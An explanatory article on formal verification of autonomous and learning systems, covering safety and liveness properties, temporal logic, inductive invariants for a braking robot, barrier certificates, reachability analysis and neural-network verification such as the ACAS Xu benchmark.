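# Formal verification of autonomous systems that learn and interact with their environment

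## What it means to verify an autonomous system

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a written requirement. Engineers state the requirement in a precise language, describe the system in mathematics, and run software that searches for a proof that the system, as described, meets the requirement. The practice was developed for computer chips and conventional programs. Chip designers use it routinely, and *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) lists Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that apply it.

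An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses its surroundings and acts on them with little or no human direction, such as a driverless car, an inspection drone, or a robot that carries parcels. Verifying one takes more than checking its program, because whether it behaves well depends on what happens around it.

### Three inputs and an answer

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, set out the verification question in terms of three inputs:

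- a **system model**, which describes the thing under test;
- an **environment model**, which describes its surroundings;
- a **specification**, which is the requirement in mathematical form.

The verification tool reports whether the system meets the requirement. If it doesn't, the tool usually gives a counterexample, which is a run of the system that breaks the requirement. A run is one complete sequence of states that the system and its environment pass through, and it may never end. If the system does meet the requirement, some tools also supply a proof that others can inspect.

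Wing writes the same question as a formula, E, M ⊨ P, which means that the model M satisfies the property P in environment E. If M is a device driver, E might describe the operating system around it. If M is a self-driving car, E has to describe traffic, roads and pedestrians, which is much harder.

### A delivery robot in a corridor

For example, a robot might work in a corridor ten cells long. It collects a parcel in cell 1, carries it to cell 10 and goes back for the next. Between cells 5 and 6 is a door, which people who use the building can open or shut at any time. At each step the robot reads a door sensor and then either moves one cell or waits. Its controller keeps it heading for its current destination, but makes it wait if the next move leads through the door and the sensor reads "closed".

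The robot's owners require that it never hit the closed door and that it eventually deliver every parcel. Neither requirement implies the other. For example, a robot that never leaves cell 1 meets the first requirement but delivers no parcels.

The usual model is a transition system. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a set of states, a set of actions, a relation that lists which states can follow each state under each action, a set of starting states, and labels that record which simple facts hold in each state. In the corridor, a state consists of the robot's cell (ten possibilities), the position of the door (two) and whether the robot has a parcel on board (two), which makes 40 states. In each state the rule fixes the robot's move, and the people may then leave the door open or shut, so there are 80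 possible steps to check.

The answer depends on whether the door can close after the sensor reading and before the robot moves. If the environment model allows this, the tool returns "no" with a counterexample: the robot arrives in cell 5 with a parcel, the sensor reads "open", somebody pushes the door shut, and the robot drives into it. If the model instead includes a latch that holds the door still while the robot moves, all 80 steps pass and the tool returns "yes". The robot's program is the same in both cases, and only the environment model differs. If the real door has no latch, the robot can still hit it even though the proof is valid.

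Neither version guarantees delivery. In the model, people can leave the door shut forever, so the counterexample to the delivery requirement is an endless run in which the robot waits in cell 5.

### Proof and test

A test checks one run of the system. In the corridor, people can leave the door in either of two positions at each step. That gives about a million possible door histories over 20 steps and more than 10³⁰ over 100 steps, too many for any testing programme to check.

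A proof covers every possible run. In the corridor, every run moves among the same 40 states, with each step drawn from the same 80. A program that checks those 80 steps has therefore checked every run, including those that never end. Model checking, a family of tools that explore every state a model can reach, is based on this idea.

The number of states multiplies with each thing added to the model. A second robot in the corridor raises the count from 40 to 800, and a third raises it to 16,000, even without modelling batteries, speeds or camera images. Much of the skill in verification is in building models that are small enough to check but accurate enough for the results to apply to the real system.

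Falsification, which falls between a single test and a proof, is a directed search in simulation for a run that violates the specification. Seshia and colleagues count it as formal verification because it starts from a formal requirement. Manganaris and colleagues reasonably keep the two separate, because a search that finds no violation does not guarantee that the system meets the specification.

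### Policies, learning and the closed loop

A **policy** is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action, based on the current state or its sensor readings of that state. The corridor robot's policy fits in one sentence, but most interesting policies take longer to describe.

**Reinforcement learning** is a way to obtain a policy by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward over time. A designer might give the corridor robot ten points for each delivery, deduct a hundred for each collision, and let training determine the policy.

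A **neural network controller** is a policy in the form of a neural network, which is a large formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. The controller takes in sensor readings and outputs commands. Training sets the numbers, so no engineer writes the rule that the network computes.

The usual mathematical model for reinforcement learning is a **Markov decision process**, or MDP. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a function P(s, a, s′) that gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. In an MDP of the corridor, the door might shut with probability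 0.1 at each step, whereas the transition system above only lists shutting as possible.

A **closed loop** is a controller and its environment, each acting on the other. For example, a robot's command changes its position, the new position changes the sensor reading, and that reading determines the next command. An analysis of the controller alone leaves out this feedback and covers only one decision at a time.

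### What ordinary software has and a robot lacks

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, describe what they consider the most salient difference between verifying traditional software and verifying AI systems. The correctness of traditional software is relative to "a fixed and known machine model", whereas a robot's designers know its environment only in part. Their example of successful verification of traditional software is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program on which everything else in a computer runs). Its developers checked it mathematically against a formal specification, which gives a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. They could do so because a processor follows documented rules that stay the same whatever the kernel does.

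Russell and colleagues give the general form of a verification theorem: if the environment satisfies the assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies the requirements ψ. For a kernel, φ concerns a machine, but for the corridor robot it concerns people, who may shut doors. Even if φ is true, ψ may not accurately describe what the owners wanted.

Designers can instead try to prove only that the system acts correctly given the information it has, so they don't have to model the real environment. For the corridor robot, the theorem would be "the robot never drives at the door while its sensor reads 'closed'". This is much easier to prove but weaker, since it doesn't cover a broken sensor or a door that swings shut at the wrong moment.

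Designers who cannot predict what a system will encounter in its environment have a strong reason to let it learn. But learning makes the system, like its environment, difficult to model.

### Trained, interacting, still learning

Discussions of "verifying AI" often conflate three properties of a system: it was trained, it acts on its environment, and it keeps learning during use. A single robot may have all three, but each complicates a different part of verification.

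When a system is trained and then frozen, the difficulty is in the system model. Seshia and colleagues point out that a deep network is hard to model even after training is frozen, although by then all its parameters are known and fixed. Wing describes such a network, crudely by her own account, as a tangle of if-then-else statements that no human would be likely to write. The computation needed for an exact check can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

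Mature tools exist for this job. For a corridor robot with a frozen network, an engineer would take every sensor reading within some noise margin of "closed door ahead" and try to prove that the network never outputs "forward". The check involves a single decision and needs no model of the environment. Marzari and colleagues call such one-step methods the most mature class of tools for reinforcement learning policies, and only three entries in their catalogue cover more than one decision.

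When a system acts in a closed loop, verifying it depends heavily on the environment model, because the system's policy helps determine which situations it meets next. Small errors can add up, and a policy that passes a robustness check at every step may still lead to a crash many steps later.

The ACAS Xu system tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn away from another aircraft. Its rules filled a very large table, which researchers compressed by a factor of 1,000 into 45 neural networks for an early prototype. These networks became a popular benchmark for verification, and most of the work checked single decisions, such as whether the networks command a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

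In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the closed-loop system by joining the networks to a model of two aircraft in flight. They worked backwards from near-collisions to see whether any permitted starting position could lead to one. They assumed perfect sensors, an immediate response to every command and an intruder that only flies straight, all of which favoured the system. The analysis usually produced a counterexample in under a minute, and when they replayed such cases on the original networks, the failures occurred there too. In one of them, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path.

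The same study lets us compare proof with testing directly. For encounters in which the two aircraft start at different heights and converge, Bak and Tran ran 150 million random simulations, and only about seven ended in a near-collision. The system's own aircraft was flying at 343 feet per second or slower in all of those, but the backward analysis found a failure at 964 feet per second. Bak and Tran also proved that no near-collision occurs in these encounters when that aircraft's speed is restricted to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof required 3.7 million cases and about 32 minutes of computing.

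That proof applies to a version of the system that rounds its position, speed and heading to a grid before the networks run, and it does not automatically carry over to the original networks. It also checks for collisions only once a second. Still, examining the networks one decision at a time could not have produced even this limited result.

If a system keeps learning while in use, the system model used to verify it goes out of date. Suppose engineers prove on Monday that the corridor robot's network never drives it into the door, and the robot then spends the week adjusting that network to the habits of the people in the building. On Friday the proof is still valid, but only for Monday's network. Seshia and colleagues suggest either allowing in advance for whatever changes learning may bring or repeating the verification as the system changes. Allowing for changes in advance requires a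 description of everything the learner might become. Repeated verification has to be fast enough to keep pace with the learning.

Russell and colleagues thought much work remained before anyone could be highly confident that a learning agent would learn to meet its design criteria in realistic settings. A decade later, *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck et al., 2026), a report from a workshop of verification and robotics researchers, describes promising work on systems that learn their behaviour but also many research problems that are still unsolved. It also warns that a change in the environment after deployment can invalidate earlier verification results, even for systems that don't learn.

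Their collection of case studies covers eleven projects, including a spacecraft arm that grasps debris and a robot that inspects nuclear plants. Machine learning plays no central part in eight of them, so much of the experience with real robots concerns decision rules that people wrote. One of the eight is a household assistant at the University of Hertfordshire, whose behaviour comes from groups of high-level rules. Researchers verified its decision-making with model checkers. Residents can add behaviours, so this system also changes after verification. However, each change is a new rule built from existing parts, and the researchers could extend their verification support to these additions.

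## Safety, liveness and the horizon of a requirement

The corridor robot's owners want it never to hit the closed door and eventually to deliver every parcel. A recording that ends when the robot hits the door proves that it broke the first requirement, but no recording, however long, can prove that it broke the second, because the robot might still deliver the parcels later.

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, named these two kinds of requirement. Robert Floyd had earlier shown how to prove that a single-process program never stops with a wrong answer and that it does stop. Lamport later recalled that few multiprocess algorithms were meant to stop, so Floyd's two properties needed generalising. In the 1977 paper, a safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. In one of the paper's examples,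 one process sends messages to another through a buffer, and a safety property is that the sender never puts a message into a full buffer.

### Exact definitions

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the idea precise. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, and if a program stops, they repeat its final state forever. A property is a set of runs, and a system has the property if all its runs belong to the set. Then:

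- P is a **safety property** if every run outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P. In symbols, if σ ∉ P, there is an i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every β, where σᵢ is the first i states of σ and β is any infinite continuation.
- P is a **liveness property** if every finite sequence of states has at least one continuation that lands in P. In symbols, for every finite α there is a β such that αβ ∈ P.

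A violation of a safety property happens at an identifiable step, and nothing afterwards can undo it. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite number of steps. The good thing it requires can be an endless series of events, such as deliveries that never stop, rather than something that happens at a single step.

Whether a requirement is a safety or liveness property depends only on the requirement, not on the robot or the building, because the continuations in these definitions include sequences of states that the system could never produce. If somebody bricks up the doorway while the robot waits in cell 5 with a parcel, delivery becomes impossible, but "deliver eventually" is still a liveness property because one can write down a continuation in which the parcel arrives.

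### Writing requirements in temporal logic

**Linear temporal logic**, or LTL, is a language for requirements on runs, which Amir Pnueli introduced to program verification in 1977. It starts from simple facts that are true or false in each state, joins them with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→), and adds operators for time:

- X p: p is true at the next step.
- G p: p is true now and at every later step ("always").
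- F p: p is true now or at some later step ("eventually").
- p U q: q becomes true at some step, and p stays true until then ("until").

In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) write three standard control exercises as LTL formulas. Balancing a pole on a cart is `G up`, driving a car up to a goal is `F goal`, and swinging a pendulum upright and keeping it there is `F G up`.

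For the corridor robot, let *hit* be true in a state if the robot has just driven into the closed door, and let *delivered* be true if it has just handed over a parcel in cell 10. The first requirement is G ¬hit. If the next parcel is always waiting in cell 1 and the robot takes parcels in turn, the requirement to deliver every parcel becomes G F delivered, which means that at every moment another delivery will follow.

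Such formulas are easy to get slightly wrong. G (loaded → F delivered) means that whenever the robot has a parcel on board, a delivery follows. A robot that never picks up a parcel satisfies this, even though the formula looks like a reasonable version of what the owners want.

### Deadlines, deadlocks and "until"

"Deliver the first parcel within ten minutes" is a safety property, even though it requires something good to happen. If the robot takes one step a second and 600 steps pass without a delivery, no continuation can repair the failure. "Deliver the first parcel eventually" is a liveness property because it has no deadline, so every finite sequence of steps can still be continued to a delivery.

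No safety property can replace the requirement that a robot "eventually" delivers. Suppose a safety property allows every run in which the robot delivers, however late. If the robot instead waits forever, each finite beginning of that run is also the beginning of a run with a very late delivery, which the property allows. By definition, a safety property excludes a run only if it excludes some finite beginning of it, so this property must also allow the endless wait. Designers who use only safety properties therefore have to set a deadline or accept a robot that may never deliver.

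Alpern and Schneider list freedom from deadlock as a safety property. Two robots deadlock if they meet head-on in the corridor, which is too narrow for them to pass, and each waits for the other to back away. The bad thing is their arrival in a state from which neither will ever move again, and it happens at a definite step. Freedom from deadlock does not guarantee progress, because the robots could instead both reverse one cell and come forward again, forever, without delivering anything. A deadline for the first delivery would exclude that behaviour, and so would the liveness requirement that they eventually deliver.

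Some requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties. One example is "the robot keeps the parcel on board until it reaches cell 10" (loaded U arrived). It is not a liveness property because a finite recording can show a violation, such as the robot dropping the parcel in cell 3. It is not a safety property either, because the robot can also violate it by waiting at the door with the parcel forever, which no finite recording can show. Alpern and Schneider split such a requirement into a safety property, that the robot never drops the parcel before arriving, and a liveness property, that it eventually arrives.

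They proved that every property splits in this way. Their proof uses topology, but a short argument works without it. Given a property P, let S contain every run whose finite beginnings can all be continued to runs in P. This is the smallest safety property that contains P. Let L contain every run in P and every run outside S. The runs in both S and L are then exactly the runs in P. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning can be continued to a run in L. If some continuation is in P, it is also in L. If none is, every continuation falls outside S and is therefore in L.

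The same paper contains a less well-known theorem: as long as there are at least two states, every property is also the conjunction of two liveness properties. For example, "the robot never hits the door" is equivalent to the following pair:

- The robot never hits the door, or it ends up parked in cell 1 forever.
- The robot never hits the door, or it ends up parked in cell 10 forever.

Each requirement is a liveness property, since a robot that has already hit the door can still park. But it can't park in both places forever, so a robot that meets both requirements never hits the door. Two liveness properties can therefore together forbid something that neither forbids alone, and classifying requirements one by one does not classify the whole list. Alpern and Schneider report that Gordon Plotkin, whose topological description of safety and liveness they used, disliked their definition of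 liveness for this reason.

### The robot that never moves

A robot that stays parked in cell 1 avoids the closed door, and it also never speeds, enters the lift or runs over anyone's foot. It satisfies every requirement that only lists states or actions to avoid, provided that parking there isn't forbidden and nothing around the robot can force it into a forbidden state. An engineer could therefore prove many such requirements without learning whether the robot is useful.

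In *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, Manna and Pnueli (1990) give the classical example of what they call underspecification. Several processes share a resource, and the specification requires only that no two use it at the same time. A program that never lets any process use the resource meets this specification. Manna and Pnueli recommend using the types of property as a checklist and asking, for each type, whether the system needs a property of that type.

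A deadline is a safety property, and the parked robot violates it. Safety properties can therefore force a robot to act, but only by setting a time limit. No controller can guarantee that the robot will meet a deadline in the corridor, because people may keep the door shut for longer than any deadline allows. To prove that the robot delivers within ten minutes, engineers would have to assume a limit on how long people leave the door shut. Proving that it eventually delivers requires only the weaker assumption that people keep opening the door.

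### Invariants and countdowns

Lamport observed in 1977 that the techniques for proving safety and liveness are quite different from one another.

To prove a safety property, one looks for an **invariant**, a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. Lamport proved that the number of messages in the message buffer stays between zero and the buffer's capacity. In the corridor whose door has a latch, "the robot has not hit the door" is itself an invariant, and checking the 80 possible steps proves this. In larger systems, finding a suitable invariant is often the hard part.

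A liveness proof also needs a reason why the good thing cannot be put off forever. The usual one is a **well-founded argument**, which relies on a quantity that falls with each step and cannot fall forever, such as a whole number that never drops below zero. Suppose somebody props the corridor door open. A loaded robot in cell c is 10 − c moves from its next delivery. An empty one must go back c − 1 cells and then forward nine, a total of c + 8 moves. Each move lowers the count by one, so a delivery always comes within 18 moves. The count then restarts at 18, so deliveries never stop. A count used this way is called a ranking function.

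If people can shut the door, the count stays the same while the robot waits, so the argument fails. It should fail, because the requirement is false in that model.

For about ten years, the link between each kind of property and its method of proof rested on experience. Alpern and Schneider (1987), in *Recognizing safety and liveness*, proved it for a large class of properties. They express a requirement as a Büchi automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a run one step at a time. Some of its states are marked as accepting, and it accepts a run if it passes through accepting states infinitely often. It can reject a run in two ways:

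- It reaches a point where it has no permitted transition for what it reads next.
- It keeps going forever but, from some point on, never visits an accepting state again.

To prove that a system meets the requirement, an engineer has to rule out dead ends with an invariant and endless runs without accepting states with a falling quantity. If the requirement is a safety property, one can delete the automaton's useless states and mark all the rest as accepting without changing which runs it accepts. Only dead ends can then cause a rejection, so an invariant is enough. If the requirement is a liveness property, dead ends cannot occur, and the proof needs a falling quantity. It still needs an invariant to establish which situations the system can get into.

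Alpern and Schneider's 1987 proof covers deterministic automata, in which the run so far determines the current state. These automata can't express some LTL requirements, such as "from some point on, p is always true." Alpern and Schneider note that later work extended the approach to nondeterministic automata, which can express this requirement.

### The Manna–Pnueli classes

"Deliver at least once" and "keep delivering forever" are both liveness properties, although the second requires much more. Manna and Pnueli drew finer distinctions based on how many of a run's finite prefixes must belong to a given set of good sequences. A requirement is a safety property if all of them must, a **guarantee** property if at least one must, a **recurrence** property if infinitely many must, and a **persistence** property if all but finitely many must.

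**Obligation** properties combine safety and guarantee properties using "and", "or" and "not", and **reactivity** properties combine recurrence and persistence properties in the same way. At the bottom of the hierarchy are **finite-horizon** properties, for which it is always clear after a known number of steps whether they hold. Yang and colleagues call them "finitary".

| Class | What it demands | Robot requirement | In LTL |
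|---|---|---|---|
| Finitary | An outcome that a fixed number of steps settles | Deliver the first parcel within 600 steps | delivered ∨ X delivered ∨ X X delivered ∨ … (up to 600 X's) |
| Safety | Something holds always | Never hit the closed door | G ¬hit |
| Guarantee | Something happens at least once | Deliver at least one parcel | F delivered |
| Obligation | A combination of safety and guarantee | Never hit the door, and deliver at least one parcel | G ¬hit ∧ F delivered |
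| Recurrence | Something happens again and again | Keep delivering forever | G F delivered |
| Persistence | Something holds always from some point on | After a settling-in period of any length, never bump a wall again | F G ¬bump |
| Reactivity | A combination of recurrence and persistence | If people keep opening the door, keep delivering | G F open → G F delivered |

The table runs from the narrowest class to the most general. Finitary properties are exactly those that are both safety and guarantee properties. Obligation properties include all safety and guarantee properties, and every obligation property is both a recurrence and a persistence property. Reactivity includes all the other classes. Negating a safety property gives a guarantee property, and negating a recurrence property gives a persistence property. For example, the negation of "never hit the door" is "hit the door at least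 once".

These classes also include properties outside liveness. The "until" requirement above, which Alpern and Schneider count as neither safety nor liveness, is a guarantee property, because a finite run that ends in cell 10 with the parcel on board satisfies it whatever happens afterwards.

The robot's owners need the reactivity requirement. Without a condition on the door, "keep delivering forever" is false in the model. With the condition, it is true in the corridor with the latch, because the robot waits in front of the shut door and goes through the first time the sensor reads "open". The requirement sounds modest in English, but it belongs to the most general class because its fulfilment depends on other people.

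Most standard requirements belong to lower classes of the hierarchy. Spot, a software library for LTL and automata, sorts formulas into these classes automatically, and its *Exploring the temporal hierarchy of Manna & Pnueli* applies this classification to 55 requirement patterns that Dwyer and colleagues collected in 1998. Of these, 37 are safety properties, 12 are recurrence properties, and the remaining six fall into four other classes. None is finitary. The patterns are templates, so the collection doesn't show how often engineers use each one, but it suggests that even the safety requirements people write usually have no end date.

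### Three meanings of "simple"

People who call a requirement simple enough to verify may mean that a finite run can refute it, that a fixed number of steps is enough to decide whether it holds, or that each run can be judged separately. Four requirements on the robot show how these properties differ.

| Requirement | Can a finite run refute it? | Does a fixed horizon settle it? | Can one judge each run separately? |
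|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver the first parcel within 600 steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Never hit the closed door | Yes | No | Yes |
| Keep delivering forever | No | No | Yes |
| Keep the average delivery time, taken over all possible runs, below five minutes | No | No | No |

A safety requirement is one that a finite run can refute, so a test, a search or a monitor on the working robot can catch a violation when it happens. Safety requirements are also easier to prove, because reasoning about the finite beginnings of runs makes verification algorithms significantly simpler (Kupferman, 2014). But a finite run without a violation does not prove that the requirement holds, since a robot that has taken a million steps without a collision could still hit the door later.

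A fixed horizon removes this asymmetry, because once it has passed, every run has either met the requirement or broken it. *On Bounded Specifications* shows that, for systems with finitely many possible states, a single horizon works for all runs if finite evidence can always confirm the requirement when it holds and refute it when it fails. If no single horizon worked, there would be undecided beginnings of every length. Since each step has only finitely many possible states, some infinite run would then stay undecided, which the condition on evidence rules out. The result can fail with infinitely many states. For example, if a display on the robot can start at any whole number, every run eventually meets or breaks the requirement "deliver within the number of steps shown", but no single horizon works for all runs.

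A finite run can show that an agent has violated "never hit the door", but it can't show that the agent never will. This makes a large difference to a learning agent. Yang and colleagues proved that finite-horizon requirements are the only LTL requirements for which a learner in an unknown environment can guarantee near-best performance after a limited amount of experience. "Never reach state q" is one of their examples of a requirement that is not finite-horizon.

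The condition that runs can be judged separately is much weaker, and every requirement in the Manna–Pnueli hierarchy meets it. This follows from Alpern and Schneider's definition of a property as a set of runs, where a system has the property if each of its runs belongs to the set. A single run outside the set is then a complete counterexample, even if it is infinite, like the run in which the robot waits in cell 5 forever. A requirement on the average over all possible runs has no such counterexample. No single delivery, slow or fast, determines whether the system meets the five-minute requirement. Requirements that concern a whole set of runs at once are called hyperproperties, and LTL cannot express them.

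## Proving that a bad state is never reached

In the corridor model, the robot moves one cell at a time and can stop after any move. With a latch on the door, "the robot has not hit the door" was therefore an invariant by itself. A real robot has momentum. At 2 m/s it cannot stop in front of a shut door 10 cm away, so a proof about it has to take its speed into account.

### Leaving room to brake

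An invariant is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. If it also rules out every bad state, it proves safety, and engineers call it an **inductive invariant**.

Suppose the door is shut and stays shut. Let d be the robot's distance from the door and v its speed towards it, so the bad states are those with d ≤ 0. The condition d > 0 holds at the start and rules out the bad states, but the robot's motion does not preserve it. A robot 10 cm from the door and moving towards it at 2 m/s satisfies d > 0, but hits the door within a tenth of a second even with its brakes on.

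A stronger condition, d > v²/(2b), solves this because it means that the robot still has room to stop. If the brakes reduce the robot's speed v by b metres per second every second, it takes v/b seconds to stop. Its average speed in that time is v/2, so it covers v²/(2b) metres. At 2 m/s, with b = 1 m/s², it needs more than 2 m.

Braking preserves this condition. Over a very short time t, the distance d falls by vt. The speed falls by bt, which also lowers v²/(2b) by vt. Both sides shrink at the same rate, so d stays larger and the robot stops short of the door. If the two sides were equal, the robot would come to rest touching the door.

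The robot also needs a rule for when it may accelerate. Its computer chooses a new command every 0.1 s, and until then the last command stays in force. Suppose the robot is travelling at 2 m/s and can accelerate at 1 m/s². In the worst case it accelerates for the whole control period and then has to brake:

- During the control period it travels 0.2 + 0.005 = 0.205 m, and its speed rises to 2.1 m/s.
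- Stopping from 2.1 m/s takes 2.1²/2 = 2.205 m.

It may therefore accelerate only if it is more than 2.41 m from the door. If A is the acceleration and ε the control period, the general rule is

d > v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv).

At 2.2 m the robot is still safe, but a controller that can only brake or accelerate has to brake. Whether it brakes or accelerates under this rule, d > v²/(2b) still holds when the next command is due. By induction it holds after any number of commands, so checking a single control period proves the robot safe for runs of any length. With a slower computer that takes half a second per control period, the same robot would need 4.25 m before it could accelerate.

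*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) proves this rule for robots that drive along curves in a plane. The proof uses KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, which combine step-by-step decisions with continuous motion. It keeps A, b and ε as symbols, so an engineer can insert the figures for a particular robot, including a pessimistic figure for worn brakes. The proof doesn't depend on how the robot chooses among the commands that the rule permits, so it applies to a broad class of navigation software, provided that something checks each command against the rule.

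To keep the algebra manageable, Mitsch and colleagues measured distance along whichever of the two coordinate axes shows the larger gap. The theorem is still correct, but a robot that approaches an obstacle diagonally can end up keeping about 40% more distance than it needs.

Unlike a shut door, a person in the corridor may walk towards the robot. If they can walk at up to V metres per second, the rule needs an extra distance of V(ε + (v + Aε)/b), which is how far they can walk before the robot has stopped. For a walking speed of 1 m/s, this adds 2.2 m and brings the total to 4.61 m. For this case, Mitsch and colleagues proved **passive safety**, which means that no collision happens while the robot is moving, although somebody can still walk into it after it has stopped.

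*Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems* (2014) treats a formula of this kind as a requirement on the sensors, which must detect obstacles at least that far away. It also calls finding the invariant the most important manual step in the proof. In the example above, the algebra is routine once somebody has thought of comparing d with v²/(2b).

### Aircraft advisories with no time limit

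ACAS X is a collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed for aircraft with pilots. It issues vertical advisories, such as an instruction to climb. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives the form of a safety theorem for it, which, with slightly simpler symbols, is

(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)*] nocol.

The condition L has the same role as the braking rule. It holds if the current advisory will keep the aircraft apart from now on without any further advisory. In each round, the system either issues a new advisory that satisfies L or leaves the old one in place ("skip"). The pilot then accelerates, and both aircraft move. The star allows any number of rounds, and the square brackets mean that the conclusion holds in every possible run. The theorem is therefore that if an encounter starts with a safe advisory, no collision happens,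 however long the encounter lasts.

This guarantee has no time limit because it rests on an invariant, but it depends on assumptions, for example about how quickly the pilot reacts. It also covers only a system whose every new advisory satisfies L, so engineers have to check the real system's advisories against L separately.

The original proof used a version of L that refers to the aircraft's positions at all later times. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* shows how to carry the theorem over to an explicit formula for L without starting the proof again. This is useful because engineers revise their models often, and each revision could otherwise require a new proof.

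### Barrier certificates

The difference v²/(2b) − d is negative as long as the robot has room to stop. Engineers call a function that is used in this way a **barrier certificate**. In its simplest form, it is a function B of the state that meets three conditions:

- B is negative in every starting state.
- B is zero or positive in every bad state.
- B never rises while the system runs.

Suppose a function B of the system's state is zero or higher in every bad state. If B starts below zero and never increases, the system cannot reach a bad state. For the braking robot, B = v²/(2b) − d, where v is its speed, b its braking deceleration and d its distance from the obstacle. B stays constant as the robot brakes, so if B starts below zero, the robot never reaches the obstacle.

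B does rise when the robot accelerates, because the speed increases while the distance shrinks. The acceleration rule stops the acceleration early enough to keep B below zero. For such systems, the third condition can be weakened to require only that B never goes from negative to zero or above. The states where B is negative then form an inductive invariant.

Writing an invariant as a function lets software search for it. An engineer chooses a general form, such as a polynomial with unknown coefficients or a neural network, and an algorithm looks for parameter values that meet the conditions. A separate check must then confirm that the conditions hold for every state, since a search based on samples may have missed some. If the search fails, the system may still be safe, because a certificate of a different form might exist.

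### Enclosing everything the system can reach

Engineers can also calculate where the system can go. The reachable set contains every state the system can get to from its allowed starting states. For most systems with continuous motion nobody can compute it exactly, so tools compute a larger set that is easier to describe, called an **over-approximation**. The tool builds a sequence of sets R₀, R₁, R₂ and so on, such that:

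- R₀ contains every starting state.
- Each later set contains every state that the system can reach in one time step from the set before it.
- No set contains a bad state.

For continuous motion, the tool must also enclose the states the system passes through during each step. If none of the enclosing sets for the first N steps contains a bad state, no run reaches one within N steps. If a new set also lies entirely inside an earlier one, the system can never leave the sets already computed, so the guarantee holds forever. Otherwise, the guarantee ends at step N.

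Because the computed sets are too large, they can contain bad states that the system never reaches. Suppose the corridor robot was 2.1 m from the door and moving at 2 m/s when it began braking, at some time in the last second. It may still be at that distance and speed, or it may already be 0.6 m from the door at 1 m/s. In either case it will stop 10 cm short of the door. A tool that stores distance and speed as separate ranges records a distance from 0.6 to 2.1 m and a speed from 1 to 2 m/s. These ranges include a robot 0.6 m from the door at 2 m/s, which would crash, so the tool raises a false alarm.

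An over-approximation of the reachable states proves safety if it contains no bad states. If it does contain some, the system may still be safe, and the tool has to produce an actual run that ends in a bad state to show otherwise. To avoid false alarms, the tool can use shapes with slanted sides, which preserve the relationship between variables such as distance and speed, or split the starting states into small groups and analyse each one separately. Both methods take more computing time.

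*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre Dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition in which six tools worked on seven problems with nonlinear motion. Besides reachability tools, they included KeYmaera X, a successor to the theorem prover above, and PRoTECT, which searches for barrier certificates.

### Checking a trained network

These proofs are harder when a neural network chooses the commands, because nobody can read a braking rule from its parameters. But a verifier can calculate what the network can output over a whole range of inputs.

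A toy network for the robot takes as input a sensor error x between −1 and 1. It has two neurons, which compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x). Many networks use neurons of this type, called ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. The network adds the two neurons' outputs to get a score, and the robot drives forward if the score exceeds 1.5. The task is to prove that no sensor error in this range makes the robot drive forward.

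**Bound propagation** computes the range of possible values layer by layer through the network. Each of the two neurons outputs a value between 0 and 1, so their sum must lie between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the requirement. The true maximum is 1, because the two neurons are never both positive. Tracking a separate range for each neuron misses this relationship, which is the same problem as with the separate ranges for distance and speed.

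Better verifiers use straight lines as bounds instead of fixed numbers. On this range, max(0, x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and max(0, −x) is at most (1 − x)/2. These two lines add up to 1 for every x, so the sum of the two functions is never more than 1, which proves the requirement in one pass.

When even these bounds are too loose, the verifier splits the problem. In the toy network it can treat x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 separately. In each case one of the neurons is always zero, and simple ranges are enough to prove that the score is at most 1. This method, called **branch and bound**, computes bounds, splits every case that remains open, and repeats until it has proved all the cases or found an input that breaks the requirement. It can split the range of an input, as here, or split on whether a neuron is switched on. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ on/off patterns, so the method is practical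 only if good bounds settle most of the cases early.

The ACAS Xu networks, which generate turning instructions for unmanned aircraft, have 300 ReLU neurons each. They became a benchmark through Reluplex, a verifier that Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017. Reluplex adapts the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, to handle ReLUs, and splits a neuron into its two cases only when necessary. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original checks of the networks took between seconds and days, and that some never finished.

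In the 2026 competition, the same benchmark consisted of 186 checks with a limit of about two minutes each. Three tools completed them all, proving 139 of the requirements and finding counterexamples to the other 47. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, needed less than three seconds for most checks. Each check still covers a single decision, so this progress does not remove the collisions that Bak and Tran found when they analysed the networks together with the aircraft.

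### The 2026 network verification competition

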